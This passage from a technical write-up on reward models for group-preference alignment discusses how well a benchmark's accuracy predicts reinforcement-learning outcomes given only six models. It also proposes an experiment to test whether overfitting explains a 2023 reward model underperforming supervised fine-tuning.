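| InternLM2, 1.8 billion | 54.4% | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The most accurate reward model gave the best results, but the least accurate came a close second. Two others made the small model worse than it was before reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues set the penalty for drifting from the starting model to zero, so overoptimization is a likely cause.

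The rank correlation between accuracy and the final score was 0.26 for best-of-16 selection and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues call accuracy on their benchmark a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy, and the benchmark's correlations were higher than those of two older ones, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.14. But with only six models, a random ordering would produce a correlation of at least 0.26 about a third of the time, and one of at least 0.37 a quarter of the time. A correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Measuring each model's accuracy to within about 3 points in each subject doesn't make up for having so few models.

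The benchmark also can't test a reward model trained on a few dozen examples from one user, because it has only one question per user. To test such a model, a developer should run a blind comparison in which members of the group choose between the responses that it and a shared model select from the same candidates. Detecting a 60% win rate takes about 190 independent judgments.

### An experiment that would explain the 2023 result

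A new experiment could test whether overfitting made Zhao and colleagues' reward model perform worse than SFT. It would use the same base models and survey questions, holding out 200 of the 500 OpinionQA questions as a fixed test set and drawing training questions from the other 300.

Researchers should mainly vary the number of training questions, using 5, 15, 50, 150 and 300. Both methods should train on the same questions, with about 20 random draws at each size below 300, since a result based on 15 questions may depend heavily on which ones they are. The base model, the LoRA rank and the test questions should stay fixed. Researchers should tune the learning rate separately for each method on other groups' answers, so that neither method gets extra data from the target group.

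At 15 questions, they should also train three altered versions of the reward model. The first would get many more updates. The second would divide its scores by their sum instead of applying a softmax, because the softmax may have flattened good predictions in 2023. The third would start from the language model's own log-probabilities for the answers, with labels on the same scale, instead of from a new scoring head.

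During every run, the researchers should record the error on the training and test questions, both before and after the softmax turns scores into shares. They should also record how often the top-scoring option is the group's most popular answer, because the softmax doesn't change which option scores highest. These measurements would help distinguish between the possible explanations, which predict different results.

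| Explanation | What the errors would look like at 15 questions | What would close the gap with SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Training error keeps falling while test error reaches a minimum and then rises | Earlier stopping, a penalty on large weights, or more questions |
| Too little training | Training error stays high | More updates on the same questions |
| Flattening by the softmax | Both errors are low before the softmax and high after it | Dividing the scores by their sum |
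| No head start | Training error is low, but predictions for new questions stay close to uniform | Starting from the language model's log-probabilities |

More than one explanation may be true, so the researchers should also measure how much of the gap comes from overfitting. They can find the point in each run where test error was lowest, and compare SFT and the reward model at those points. If the reward model matches SFT there but loses when both train to the end, overfitting during training explains the 2023 result. If it still loses by the same margin, and a penalty on large weights doesn't help either, the main cause is something else.
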